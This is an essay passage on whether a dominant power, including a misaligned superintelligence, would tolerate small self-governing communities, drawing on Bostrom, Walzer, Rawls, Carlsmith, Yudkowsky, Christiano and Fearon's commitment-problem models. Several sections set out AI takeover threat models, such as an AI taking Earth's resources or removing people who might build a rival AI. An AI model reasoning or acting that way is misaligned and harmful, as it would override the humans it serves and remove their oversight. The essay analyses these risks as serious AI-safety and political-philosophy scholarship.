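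Inspection lowers *p*. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe if inspectors catch 0%, 90% or 99% of dangerous projects in time.

| Communities | No inspection | 90% caught | 99% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% | 9.5% |

Nobody knows the value of *p*, and it would vary greatly between communities. The religious settlement has no laboratory and refuses to use AI, so its *p* is close to zero, while the experimenters' might be far above one in a million.

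The danger also comes from individuals, wherever they live. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, nearly all of whom would live under the dominant power's own laws. At a rate of one in a million, a settlement of 3,000 would have about a 0.3% chance of containing such a person. Self-government adds to the danger mainly when it hides people from inspectors or gives them equipment that others can't get. The dominant power therefore has good reason to inspect some communities, but these numbers give it little reason to abolish them.

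### Inspecting for one forbidden thing

Bostrom considers how much inspection would be needed if a single malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions. He would call a state that refused to monitor its citizens closely enough to prevent this a "delinquent" member of the international community, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy. As an extreme case, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings and pass anything suspicious to human officers. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

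Bostrom doesn't recommend building the tag system, and he warns that even an unused one would be "turnkey totalitarianism". The tags would end the settlement's way of life, since its members refuse AI. They would also show the dominant power every draft of the political enclave's criticisms.

Much narrower inspection would often be enough. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. A dominant power could similarly check what enters a community. If the settlement has no synthesis machines, no enriched uranium and very little electricity, inspectors have no reason to enter anyone's house.

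The experimenters need dangerous equipment for legitimate work, so inspectors would have to look inside their laboratory. For such cases, Bostrom proposes *structured transparency*. Several independent parties must agree before the system operates, and each official sees only the information that a particular decision requires. For arms control, Britain and Norway developed a device that measures radiation from a sealed container and shows only a red or green light, so an inspector can confirm that the container holds weapons-grade plutonium without learning how the weapon works. A similar device in the experimenters' laboratory might search for the genetic sequences of known pathogens and report only whether it had found one.

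Both sides have to trust the device, but the host might rig it to show green, and the inspector might hide a recorder in it. Two countries with comparable engineers can build it together and check each other's work, but the experimenters could not be sure of finding a recorder that a superintelligence had hidden.

Narrow inspection also requires that inspectors can tell forbidden things from permitted ones. Bostrom imagines a world where people can easily make bombs from glass, metal and batteries. Those materials are everywhere, so inspectors would have to watch what people did with them. A dangerous new kind of mind might be just as hard to tell from a harmless one.

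False alarms are another problem. A test that wrongly flags one harmless community in a thousand would produce about a thousand false alarms among a million communities, perhaps for a single real threat. A flagged community should therefore be investigated further, not attacked. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A small community with strange habits would have good reason to fear being wrongly punished under such a policy.

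### Slavery, torture and digital minds

Slavery is the clearest case of harm that justifies intervention. The political theorist Michael Walzer points out in *The Moral Standing of States* (1980) that slaves take no part in any process of self-determination. Their masters therefore can't defend slavery as something the community decided for itself.

Torture is similar if the community's own authorities practise it or refuse to stop it. If the community's courts punish a member who tortures another, outsiders have no need to step in. The usual answer to ordinary illiberal practices, such as unequal membership rules, is the right to leave rather than intervention.

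A human community's size limits how much harm it can do to its own members. A valley of 3,000 people can't hold more than 3,000 slaves unless it brings in others. *Digital minds*, minds that run on computers, would remove that limit. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If a digital mind could run on the same power, a 100-megawatt data centre could hold five million of them. Even at 1,000 watts each, it could hold 100,000. Their owner could copy them in minutes and might run them much faster than a brain. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would live through about 82 years in a month.

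If those minds were suffering, one building could contain more misery than a large country. A dominant power could not then justify ignoring a small territory on the grounds that the territory uses few resources.

But people disagree about which minds can suffer. Some think only living organisms can, and others think any system organised in the right way can, whatever it is made of. No test settles the question. A mind's own reports are weak evidence, because its makers could have trained it to complain or never to complain.

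Uncertainty about whether digital minds are suffering makes any rule hard to write. If the dominant power may intervene only when it is certain, it may never intervene. If it may act on expected harm, a small probability is enough, since a 1% chance that five million minds are suffering gives an expected 50,000 victims. The dominant power could then shut down almost any large computer it disliked. The experimenters might also use the same argument to accuse the dominant power of mistreating its own AI workforce.

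The two sides might agree on rules of conduct more easily than on what consciousness is. For example, they could forbid anyone to run more than a set number of minds of a disputed kind, or to train minds to hide signs of distress. Inspectors could check compliance with both rules without settling the question of consciousness. The rules would still stop some harmless experiments. The dominant power would also have to follow them if it wanted the experimenters to consider them fair.

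### Treatment that people refuse

Suppose an adult in the settlement has a cancer that the dominant power could cure, but she refuses treatment on religious grounds. Mill held that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to coerce an adult. The power can make sure she knows about the cure and that nobody will stop her from accepting it, but the decision is hers.

Life extension makes this harder to accept, because she might be giving up two hundred healthy years. But a rule that allowed coercion whenever the benefit was large enough would leave people less and less freedom as technology improved. Eventually the power could offer a large benefit in exchange for almost any change in how people live, and the rule would let it impose those changes.

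Mill did not apply his harm principle to children. Courts in several countries let adult Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions but order them for children who would otherwise die. The main question is whether the child will still be able to choose as an adult. A child who dies at seven will not, so the dominant power should be able to insist on the transfusion and then send the child home. If a life-extending treatment works as well at 25 as at five, the child can decide as an adult, and nobody needs to override the parents.

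The difficult case is a treatment that works only in childhood, because the parents' refusal would fix the length of their child's life. If the child could reverse the treatment as an adult, giving it would keep both possibilities open, which is a strong reason to give it. If it were irreversible, and the settlement would never accept a treated person as a full member, either decision would close off a life the child might have wanted.

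Walzer describes a case in which intervention would benefit a whole people and require no force. He imagines an Algeria whose revolutionaries promised a secular democracy but created a repressive religious dictatorship with deep roots in the country's culture. Sweden has a chemical that, if added to the water supply, would turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat with no sense of loss. Walzer thinks the Swedish system is far better but is certain that Sweden should not use the chemical, because the Algerians' religion and politics are valuable to them.

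One can object that the women in this Algeria, whom the regime subordinates to men, may not value it at all. Walzer replies that outsiders shouldn't treat a reform movement as representing the whole people until it has won enough support to change the country on its own. The women might wait a very long time for that. But the chemical would do them little good either, since it would rewrite their minds along with everyone else's.

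### Walzer, Rawls and their critics

The Algerian example belongs to a dispute about when states may invade one another. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer argued that foreigners must presume a "fit" between a government and its people, because they know too little about another country's history and loyalties to judge otherwise. In his view, foreign armies must stay out even when a tyranny is illegitimate at home and its citizens have every right to rebel.

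Walzer allowed three exceptions to the rule against intervention. A state may help a nation already fighting to break away from an empire, it may counter another state's intervention in a civil war, and it may stop massacre or enslavement. In 1980 he added the expulsion of very large numbers of people.

Richard Wasserstrom, Gerald Doppelt, Charles Beitz and David Luban replied that this put the rights of states above those of the people in them. Such critics are often called *cosmopolitan*, because they start from the rights of individuals everywhere. Luban would permit a proportionate war to defend basic rights to security and subsistence. In his rejoinder, *The Romance of the Nation State*, he called the unified nation a myth that hides class conflict and repression. Beitz later noted in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited* (2009) that Walzer uses "fit" ambiguously, sometimes as the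 standard for a legitimate state and sometimes as a fact that can hold even in an illegitimate one.

Walzer's main reply was that an intervening power would choose the country's government in place of its people. His example was Nicaragua, where the Sandinista rebels lost a campaign against the Somoza government in 1978 and won the following year. In between, they had to gain allies by making commitments about how they would govern. A foreign army that rescued them in 1978 would have cut that bargaining short and chosen the new regime itself.

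A superintelligence might understand the settlement better than any foreign ministry understood Nicaragua, so Walzer's appeal to ignorance would carry less weight. Nardin, in *From Right to Intervene to Duty to Protect*, gives two replies to people who want to extend intervention from atrocities to everyday abuses. The practical reply is that military force is costly and often fails, and the moral reply is that communities have a right to manage their own affairs. A dominant power could use force easily and so disregard the practical reply. The moral reply would then have to be enough to rule out intervention against everyday abuses.

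On the other hand, a dominant power would make another of Walzer's fears more serious. Under a brutal global authority, as under Bostrom's bad singleton, people would have no refuge and no alternative to point to.

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a more demanding test for toleration in *The Law of Peoples* (Rawls 1999). He argued that liberal societies should accept as equals some non-liberal societies, which he called *decent peoples*. A decent people is peaceful and protects basic human rights, including freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience. Its officials sincerely believe that the law serves everyone's good. It also consults its different groups and gives dissenters a proper answer. Rawls's imagined example was Kazanistan, a Muslim country where dissent had led to reforms in the position of women.

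Rawls held that neither military intervention nor economic sanctions are justified against a society that respects these basic rights. He also thought that liberal governments should not pay other societies to become more liberal. This restriction would matter a great deal to the settlement, which could hardly ignore an offer from a power that controlled nearly all the world's wealth.

Audard notes that some critics think Rawls tolerates too much, while others think his standards are still too liberal to be universal. Tan (2005), in *International Toleration*, takes the first, cosmopolitan side. Tan thinks that liberals should criticise even a decent society if it restricts its members' freedom, but that this does not give them permission to invade it. This distinction between judgement and enforcement works well between states of similar strength, but even mild criticism from a dominant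 power may sound like a warning.

Rawls's test would protect the settlement if its council listened to its dissenters, and would probably protect the enclave. It is less helpful for judging the experimenters, because whether they respect all their members' rights depends on whether the minds they build count as members.

### How exceptions become pretexts

Every exception gives the dominant power a pretext to interfere for other reasons. Rawls mentions that the United States helped overthrow elected governments in Chile, Guatemala and Iran, and that appeals to national security made this easier even where the real motives were economic.

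Claims about danger are especially hard to check because the evidence may itself be dangerous. In Bostrom's easy-bomb story, the American government can't explain its ban on nuclear physics without teaching people how to make the bomb. A dominant power could give the same reason for not explaining a ban on the enclave's computers, and the enclave would have no way to find out whether this was true.

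People can stretch words for serious harm to cover lesser harms. Walzer observes that people often describe ordinary oppression as enslavement, as in the phrase "wage slavery". Ramsahoye would make non-interference conditional on free movement and allow "targeted interventions" to dismantle communities that trap their members. The aim is reasonable, but a young member who stays because she would miss her family is trapped in one sense of the word, and a power that wanted the community's land could use that sense to justify intervening.

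The easiest pretext for intervening is that it is for the community's own good, since any unusual way of life looks like a mistake to someone. The dominant power could even create the problem itself, for instance by cutting off the community's access to medicine and then taking over to deal with the resulting illness.

Mixed motives don't make a rescue wrong. Nardin gives the example of Vietnam, which stopped a slaughter in Cambodia by removing the Khmer Rouge, although Vietnam had a poor human rights record. A community therefore needs protection from interventions based on false emergencies more than from those with mixed motives.

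### Limiting the exceptions

One remedy is a closed list of grounds for intervention. It might include mass killing, slavery, torture by the authorities, and preparations that could kill large numbers of outsiders, but exclude the good of competent adults. Nardin adds that the intervening power must prove that the case is exceptional, and that the harm must be happening or about to happen. Iraq's attacks on its Kurdish population in the 1980s would have justified a rescue at the time, but they did not justify an invasion in 2003.

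A list of forbidden technologies would soon be out of date, because nobody can list inventions that don't yet exist. A list of forbidden outcomes would last longer but leave more room for interpretation. Even Walzer had to add to his list within three years. Someone must decide what a list of outcomes covers, and if the dominant power decides, it can extend the list through interpretation even if the list is formally closed.

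Independent judges could decide whether the dominant power may step in. Other communities would be well suited to help choose the judges, at least in cases of danger. These communities would die in the same catastrophe, so they have reason to take real evidence seriously, and they could be the next to be falsely accused. The judges could examine secret evidence without publishing it, though they would need their own experts to understand it. They could not stop a dominant power that ignored them, but they could make it harder for that power to present a seizure as a rescue.

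Proportionate measures limit the damage when an accusation is false. If the experimenters have one dangerous machine, the dominant power can remove it and leave their council, homes and other laboratories alone. The power's inspectors should leave once the danger is over. Walzer came to think that some atrocities have causes too deep for a quick rescue, and that rescuers may have to stay and help rebuild. In a small community, staying to rebuild would put outsiders in charge for years, so the power should have to prove separately that it is necessary.

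The power could also offer people a way to leave before using force. This would help adults whose community treats them badly but doesn't hold them captive. It wouldn't help outsiders in danger, and slaves can't accept the offer unless someone first forces their masters to release them.

If a digital mind leaves by being copied to a safe computer, only the copy is rescued, and the original stays where it was. A month's notice could also mean 82 more years of suffering for a mind that runs fast. But a computer can usually pause a program and save its exact state, so the minds would feel nothing while the judges considered the case. Pausing is much gentler than any comparable measure against humans, but a pause that never ended would amount to closing the laboratory. The pause should therefore expire after a fixed time unless the judges renew it, and the experimenters should be able to restart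 their machines themselves.

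## Whether a dominant power would have reason to leave communities alone

A power that nobody can punish could take a valley from 3,000 farmers without a pretext, simply because it had a use for the land. The usual reassurance is that a power holding whole galaxies would lose almost nothing by leaving the farmers alone, so even slight goodwill towards them would be enough for it to do so.

Most of the debate is about whether a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals its developers didn't intend, would spare humanity as a whole. A small community under such an AI would be in the same position as everyone else, and much of the reasoning also applies to human rulers.

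### What it would cost to spare Earth

Suppose a dominant power surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep Earth habitable, it has to let through the light that would have landed there. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius *r* and area π*r*<sup>2</sup>. By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance *d*, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*<sup>2</sup>. With *r* = 6.4 × 10<sup>6</sup> metres and *d* = 1.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> metres, Earth's share is

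π*r*<sup>2</sup> / 4π*d*<sup>2</sup> = *r*<sup>2</sup> / 4*d*<sup>2</sup> ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

So anyone who wanted to keep Earth supplied with light would have to give up very little. Sustaining the settlement alone might not take any less, because its crops depend on rain and a temperate climate. A power that wanted the settlers to go on farming in the open would have to keep much of the planet's climate working.

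Delay may be a greater loss to the AI than light. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) argues that it would be the largest loss from keeping people alive while industry expanded around them. The expansion would probably slow by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Because the universe is expanding, any delay puts some galaxies out of reach, but the AI would probably lose well under a billionth of all the resources it could ever use. Preserving Earth's environment would take more resources than moving people into shelters. Scanning people's brains and running the copies on computers might take the least, perhaps a trillionth of the total.

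These relative prices are unfortunate for the settlement because its members refuse to use AI, and many would presumably regard life as a computer program as no better than death.

### A trillionth of a superintelligence's resources

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that people care a little about what weaker creatures want, not only about having such creatures around. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on the wishes of whatever weak agents happened to exist. An AI with only a millionth as much concern would still spend a trillionth of its resources on them, which could be enough to give people good lives.

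Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that an AI would care even that much. Yudkowsky traces human kindness to a series of accidents in our history, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their use of empathy to understand one another. Christiano replies that if many separate causes each added a little kindness, kindness is less likely to be a fluke, because other minds will have their own mix of causes. An AI, for example, learns by imitating people, some of them kind, and its developers reward it for at least seeming kind. He concedes that training could remove kindness if it were a serious handicap for long enough, and he gives an AI takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

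Soares accepts that a trillionth of the AI's resources might well be enough if the AI used it in precisely the right way. His main objection is that slight care could take many other forms. An AI that wants to satisfy a baby's preferences, for instance, has to decide whether to let the baby grow up. Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guesses that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than just grant its wishes.

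*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists other possibilities. An AI might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or let those values change but steer them towards its own tastes. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. The supplement compares such an AI to human conservationists, who might well remove agonising parasites from nature if they had the technology.

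In several of these outcomes, the settlement would survive but lose its autonomy. If the power froze it in its present form, the settlement could no longer change its own rules. The power could instead keep interfering to improve the settlement for its members' own good, as the wardens of a reserve might.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares makes another argument, which doesn't depend on what people's land or bodies are worth. People who have built one superintelligence could build another that might threaten the first, and removing them may be easier than defending against whatever they build next. This motive should weaken once a power is secure enough to confiscate computer chips and watch for new ones. Unlike the settlement, the experimenters have chips, and a power with only slight goodwill may not take the trouble to find out whether their laboratory is dangerous.

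### Why being able to afford it isn't enough

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) compares a superintelligence to a billionaire who keeps his spare dollars. Leaving Earth its sunlight, about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, would be like the businessman Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion. A *maximizer*, an agent that always chooses whatever gets it the most of what it wants, will take even that sunlight if it has any use for it and no wish to spare Earth.

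If an AI cared about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone alive, and far more sunlight than that falls on Earth. Yudkowsky argues that the case for an AI sparing people because it would give up so little depends almost entirely on the AI's motive and very little on its wealth.

Gains from trade would give a dominant power no reason to leave a community alone if it could take the community's land and produce more on it. Some people hope that humans could trade for the sunlight they need, based on the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Under this law, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the more productive country saves one hour of labour in 26 by trading, and its neighbour saves five in 50. But the calculation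 assumes that both countries keep their land and workers. Human work might also be worth less than the resources people need to live, just as horses could still pull carts after cars arrived but weren't always worth the cost of feeding.

Slight care might also make no difference to what an AI does. One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagined valuing peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. A shopper with those values would spend the whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. If four billion galaxies are within reach and sparing Earth means giving up a billionth of them, an AI that compares options this way would spare Earth only if it valued Earth more than four galaxies. The essay's author replied that some kinds of care work more like a fixed share of a budget, however large the budget is. He thought that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill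 everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

Both descriptions fit some human motives, and nobody knows which would fit a superintelligence. Redwood Research originally guessed there was about a 70% chance that an AI that took over would have some small motive to keep people alive and that this motive would be enough. In the later discussion, the author gave about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about people for their own sake to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on them. Much of the remaining hope came from trade, since distant civilisations might reward an AI for keeping humans alive. But another reader pointed out that those civilisations might prefer humans kept in storage or in a pleasant zoo.

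Redwood Research also describes how a small motive could fail. An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay. Several AIs might be in an industrial race in which none could risk slowing down. Or an AI might never attend to something so unimportant. Dominance would remove the danger of a race, because a power without rivals has no one to race against. Neglect would remain a danger, particularly for a community of 3,000, which could lose its river because nobody had checked a construction plan.

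### Bargaining from equal shares and from nothing

*Stratified Utopia* (2025) describes a moral trade that needs no goodwill on either side. Like Forethought's easygoers, people with everyday values, such as raising children or looking after a holy site, mainly want resources near Earth. People with expansive values, such as creating as much happiness as possible, can use any number of distant galaxies. If the first group took the resources near Earth and the second took the distant galaxies, each could have about 99% of what it wanted.

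The essay gives a small model. Let *x* be the share of near resources that goes to the expansive side, and *y* its share of distant resources. The two sides' levels of satisfaction are

*U*<sub>m</sub> = 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*) for everyday values

*U*<sub>e</sub> = *x* + 100*y* for expansive values

Suppose each side starts with half of everything and keeps it if talks fail. Each then has 50.5. If they swap, so that *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, each has 100. This swap is the solution under two standard theories of bargaining. In John Nash's theory, the solution is the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, here 49.5 × 49.5. In Kalai and Smorodinsky's, it is the deal that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

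Suppose the expansive side is a dominant power and the side with everyday values is the community. The power starts with everything and keeps it all if talks fail.

| Situation | Community's satisfaction | Power's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Each side starts with half | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| They swap | 100 | 100 |
| The power starts with everything | 0 | 101 |
| The power gives up the near resources | 100 | 100 |

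If the power gave up the near resources, total satisfaction would nearly double, from 101 to 200. But the power would lose 1 unit of satisfaction and get nothing in return, so the two sides have no bargain to make.

The power would spare the community only if it cared about the community's satisfaction as well as its own. Let *w* be the weight it gives to each unit of the community's satisfaction. It does better by sparing the community if

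100 + 100*w* > 101, or *w* > 0.01

More generally, if the power gives up *c* by sparing a community and the community gains *b*, the power will spare it only if it gives the community's satisfaction a weight above *c*/*b*. The figure of 0.01 depends on invented numbers and on how one compares the two sides' satisfaction, but the weight must be above zero whenever the power gives up anything. If sparing the valley meant giving up a billionth as much and helped the community just as much, a weight of just over one part in 100 billion would be enough, though a power with no concern for the community would still take the valley.

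In the same model, a community would need very little property to manage without the power's goodwill. If the power starts with a share *s* of both kinds of resource, the swap changes its satisfaction from 101*s* to 100, so it gains as long as *s* is below 100/101, or about 99%. A community that held the other 1% securely could trade its distant galaxies for all the near resources. But the starting shares are what each side keeps if talks fail, so a legal title that the power could cancel without losing anything would give the community no bargaining power.

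Goodwill can also give the power a reason to interfere. Suppose it cares about the settlers' welfare as it judges it, and puts that welfare at 150 under its management but only 100 if they run their own affairs. The power gives up 1 either way. If *w* is the weight it gives their welfare, leaving them alone is worth 100 + 100*w* to it and managing them is worth 100 + 150*w*, so it prefers to manage them whenever *w* is positive. More goodwill of this kind would make the power keener to interfere, which is Soares's worry about teaching aliens friendship.

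### Values that cannot share a universe

*Stratified Utopia* gives its own outcome a chance of only about 5%, by multiplying four rough guesses:

- a 75% chance that resources go to whoever values them most
- a 50% chance that everyday and expansive values have comparable influence when the division happens
- a 45% chance that they still want different resources by then
- a 30% chance that the division lasts.

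If a dominant power had purely expansive values, the two sides could not have comparable influence, and the essay accepts that one side would then take everything. The division could still happen if a single ruler held both kinds of value, but his everyday values might protect only his own family and holy places.

Even a successful division might not give communities self-government. The essay proposes "firewalls" that stop information from the outer regions reaching the inner ones. People near Earth would not know that stranger and perhaps better lives existed elsewhere, so they couldn't choose to leave. Some would move outward only after death, if they would have agreed to it on reflection.

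One reader objected that some people's ideal worlds rule each other out. If one person thinks wild nature is full of suffering, and another thinks that life in an environment managed by AI is torture, no boundary will satisfy them both. The essay's author replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually think on a large scale, so they would care far more about distant resources. But the author had no good answer for anyone who cared only about whether suffering existed on Earth. Disputed holy sites are a more common problem. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple in Jerusalem, and others if the al-Aqsa Mosque were removed to make room for it.

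This objection weakens the argument from cheapness even for a tiny community, because *c* has to include everything the power objects to about the community, as well as the resources the community uses. If the settlement slaughters cattle and the power cares deeply about animals, the slaughter might matter more to the power than losing a galaxy. A vain ruler might likewise give up a great deal to silence the political enclave, even though it occupies only one town.

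### Respecting boundaries for their own sake

So far, the power has weighed what it would gain from a community against what the community would lose. Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* describes a different kind of restraint. Clippy is an imagined AI that wants only to make paperclips and turns everyone's atoms into them. Carlsmith points out that a strict utilitarian with enough power would also have a use for everyone's atoms, as material for producing pleasure as efficiently as possible.

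Carlsmith thinks decent people differ from both because they give some weight to what others want and respect certain boundaries, treating a person's body, home and property as largely that person's own business. He uses the term *meddling preferences* for wishes about what other people do within their own space. He imagines a kind, law-abiding sect whose members spend their money on paperclips and store them in their garages. A liberal might think this wasteful, but would have no more right to stop it than to confiscate a neighbour's stamps.

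Carlsmith then supposes that the sect becomes dominant. Its members are cleverer and better organised than other people, and by honest means they come to hold more power than all other groups combined. They turn most of the galaxies into paperclips, but leave everyone else secure in private spaces that are very large by today's standards. Carlsmith would regard this as a catastrophic waste, but a very different wrong from killing people and taking what they have. The religious settlement might hardly notice the waste. Because the sect respects boundaries, the settlement would be safer under it, despite its absurd aims, than under a ruler with admirable aims who ignored boundaries.

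In the bargaining model, this kind of respect removes the option of seizing the valley rather than increasing *w*. The option is gone no matter how much the power could gain from the land or how well it could manage the settlers. This kind of respect therefore also addresses well-meant interference, which ordinary goodwill can make worse.

Carlsmith doesn't think the boundaries are clear or absolute. People disagree about what makes something someone's property, and he accepts that outsiders may cross a boundary to stop torture or slavery, including the abuse of digital minds. Minimal rules could also fail to protect people who can't compete. He mentions a future in which everyone obeys the law and respects property, but all conscious beings gradually lose what they own or die out.

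Carlsmith also asks what makes a boundary hold in practice. In the world Yudkowsky describes, only hard power and ethics can enforce one. A small community would have no hard power against a dominant power, so it would have to rely on the dominant power's ethics. Tolerance has often been useful as well as right, because groups of similar strength usually do better by cooperating than by fighting, but a power with no equals would lose much of this incentive. Carlsmith thinks there may be important stages before any power becomes that dominant, when humans and AI systems are still fairly evenly matched and tolerance would benefit both.

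### Would a human ruler be more restrained than an AI?

Humans, at least, already have this ethic. Carlsmith recounts a conversation in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer by slow-moving aliens who practised something like factory farming. Both agreed that Fridman wouldn't simply slaughter the aliens to escape. Yudkowsky thinks such niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures. As Carlsmith understands him, Yudkowsky expects an AI with built-in prohibitions to look for the nearest action they don't rule out.

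But most people's reluctance to slaughter aliens is weak evidence about the sort of person who ends up ruling the world. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person. Current models are much more patient, honest and selfless than people, and developers can choose training data that encourages good behaviour. This advantage might shrink as developers train AI systems more for economically useful work.

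But anyone who seizes the world is unlikely to be typical. Davidson thinks a human takeover would suggest a ruler with the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. An AI takeover would suggest that attempts to align the AI had failed and that its values might be alien. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* adds that AI values are much more uncertain than human ones, which could reverse the comparison.

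Even if AI systems were more decent than humans on average, AI usurpers could be worse than human ones if decency varied more among AI systems. As an invented example, suppose decency follows a bell curve in both groups. Humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only the least decent 5% of each group would seize power, the human usurpers would average about −2.1 and the AI usurpers about −5.2. With a narrower spread of AI values, the human usurpers could be worse.

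This comparison doesn't apply to a power that never seized anything, such as a country that outgrew the rest of the world or an AI that people deliberately put in charge. Carlsmith notes that seeking power can compromise a person's values, because many of those values concern who may take power and how. A community can therefore learn something about a ruler from how he rose, since one who broke laws and promises to win has shown how he treats boundaries that are in his way.

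A ruler with a clean record is harder to judge, because he may have behaved well only while others could still punish him. Carlsmith imagines a paperclip sect with an excellent record. He admits it would be natural to wonder whether the sect would still behave well once it gained power, but he avoids the problem by supposing that everyone somehow knows it would.

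## Why a promise from a far stronger party is hard to believe

Even if a community knew its ruler's character, it could have good reason to doubt the ruler's promises, because keeping them may no longer serve the ruler when the time comes. Political scientists call this the *commitment problem*. Solving it requires a *credible commitment*, a pledge that the other side has good reason to believe.

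Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to kill the other by stealth, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Both would gain from a truce, but without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can trust the other to keep it. Expecting to meet again doesn't solve the problem, because a dead man can't retaliate. The truce can fail even if both men understand what the other wants and neither changes his mind.

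The problem gets worse when one side is growing stronger. Before 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have gained by promising not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans later, since this could have removed a reason for them to attack. Fearon thinks the promise wasn't worth proposing because it was so obviously unenforceable. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy, so Russia would have adopted one. In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded.

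### How much a rising power can promise

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out the limit. Suppose two sides share benefits worth 1 a year. The *discount factor*, *d*, is the value of a benefit next year relative to the same benefit now. If *B* is the present value of the whole stream, and *M* is what the rising side could secure by force from next year on, the most it can credibly promise the other side is

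1 + *d*(*B* − *M*)

The dominant power can hand over everything this year. From next year on, it will always insist on at least *M*, so it can credibly promise only what is left after it takes *M*.

With *d* = 0.95, *B* is 20. Suppose the declining side has an even chance of winning a war now, and the war would destroy a tenth of the benefits, leaving 18. Fighting is then worth 9 to the declining side, and it will prefer peace only if the rising side can credibly promise it at least that much.

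| Rising side's chance of winning next year | Benefits lost in a war next year | Most it can credibly promise now |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 10.6 |
| 95% | 10% | 3.8 |
| 100% | None | 1 |

A deal is possible when power shifts slowly, but not when the shift is large and rapid. A power that will be dominant by next year can credibly promise benefits this year, but none after that.

A state in the second or third row would attack while it still could. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state builds superintelligence, and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant. The rising state might avoid war by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory were sometimes willing to let their neighbours make matching gains. But a farming valley can't threaten anyone with war, so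 a rising power has no such reason to compensate it.

These calculations assume that each side wants as much as it can get. A power that cared about the community, or respected its boundaries, might take less than *M*. The promise would then depend on that attitude lasting.

### Keeping a promise every year or breaking it once

Selfish parties can sometimes keep promises because they want to go on dealing with each other. Suppose a power promises to leave the settlement its valley. Each year it gains *b* from the settlers' cooperation, for instance from their taxes or skilled work. It could instead break the promise, take a one-off gain *g* and lose their cooperation for good. The cooperation is worth *b* + *bd* + *bd*<sup>2</sup> + …, so the power keeps its word if

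*b*/(1 − *d*) > *g*

The table uses *g* = 15.

| Yearly gain *b* | Discount factor *d* | Value of cooperation | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 20 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 2 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 20 | Yes |
| 0 | Any value below 1 | 0 | No |

A very patient power will keep a promise that brings it only a small benefit each year. But if AI makes the settlers' labour worthless and they have nothing else to offer, that benefit, *b*, falls to zero, and patience no longer gives the power a reason to keep its promise.

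Patience may help even less than the table suggests, because land produces something every year. If the valley's land would give the power *h* a year, then *g* = *h*/(1 − *d*), and the condition becomes *b* > *h*. Greater patience raises the value the power places on the settlers' future taxes and on the future output of a data centre on their fields in the same proportion.

A good record is also weak evidence that the power will keep its promise. With *g* = 15 and *d* = 0.95, the power does better by waiting another year to take the valley as long as *b* is above 0.75. If *b* started at 1 and fell by 0.1 a year, the power would keep its promise for three years and break it in the fourth. During those three years, it would behave just like a power that meant to keep the promise forever.

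The threat that other communities would punish a breach protects the settlement only if the power can't take on all of them at once, which a dominant power can do. Suppose eight communities each contribute 0.1 a year, and all of them would stop cooperating if the power wronged one. Their cooperation is worth 16 in total, which is enough to deter the power from wronging one community for a gain of 15. But the power could break all eight promises at once, gaining 120 and losing the same 16.

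The situation isn't hopeless for every community. A power with whole galaxies might have so little use for one more valley that *g* was only 0.001, and then a *b* of 0.0001 would be enough. The enclave's honest criticism might be worth at least that much to a ruler who wanted to hear it. The settlers may find it harder to offer something that the power wants and can't take or make for itself.

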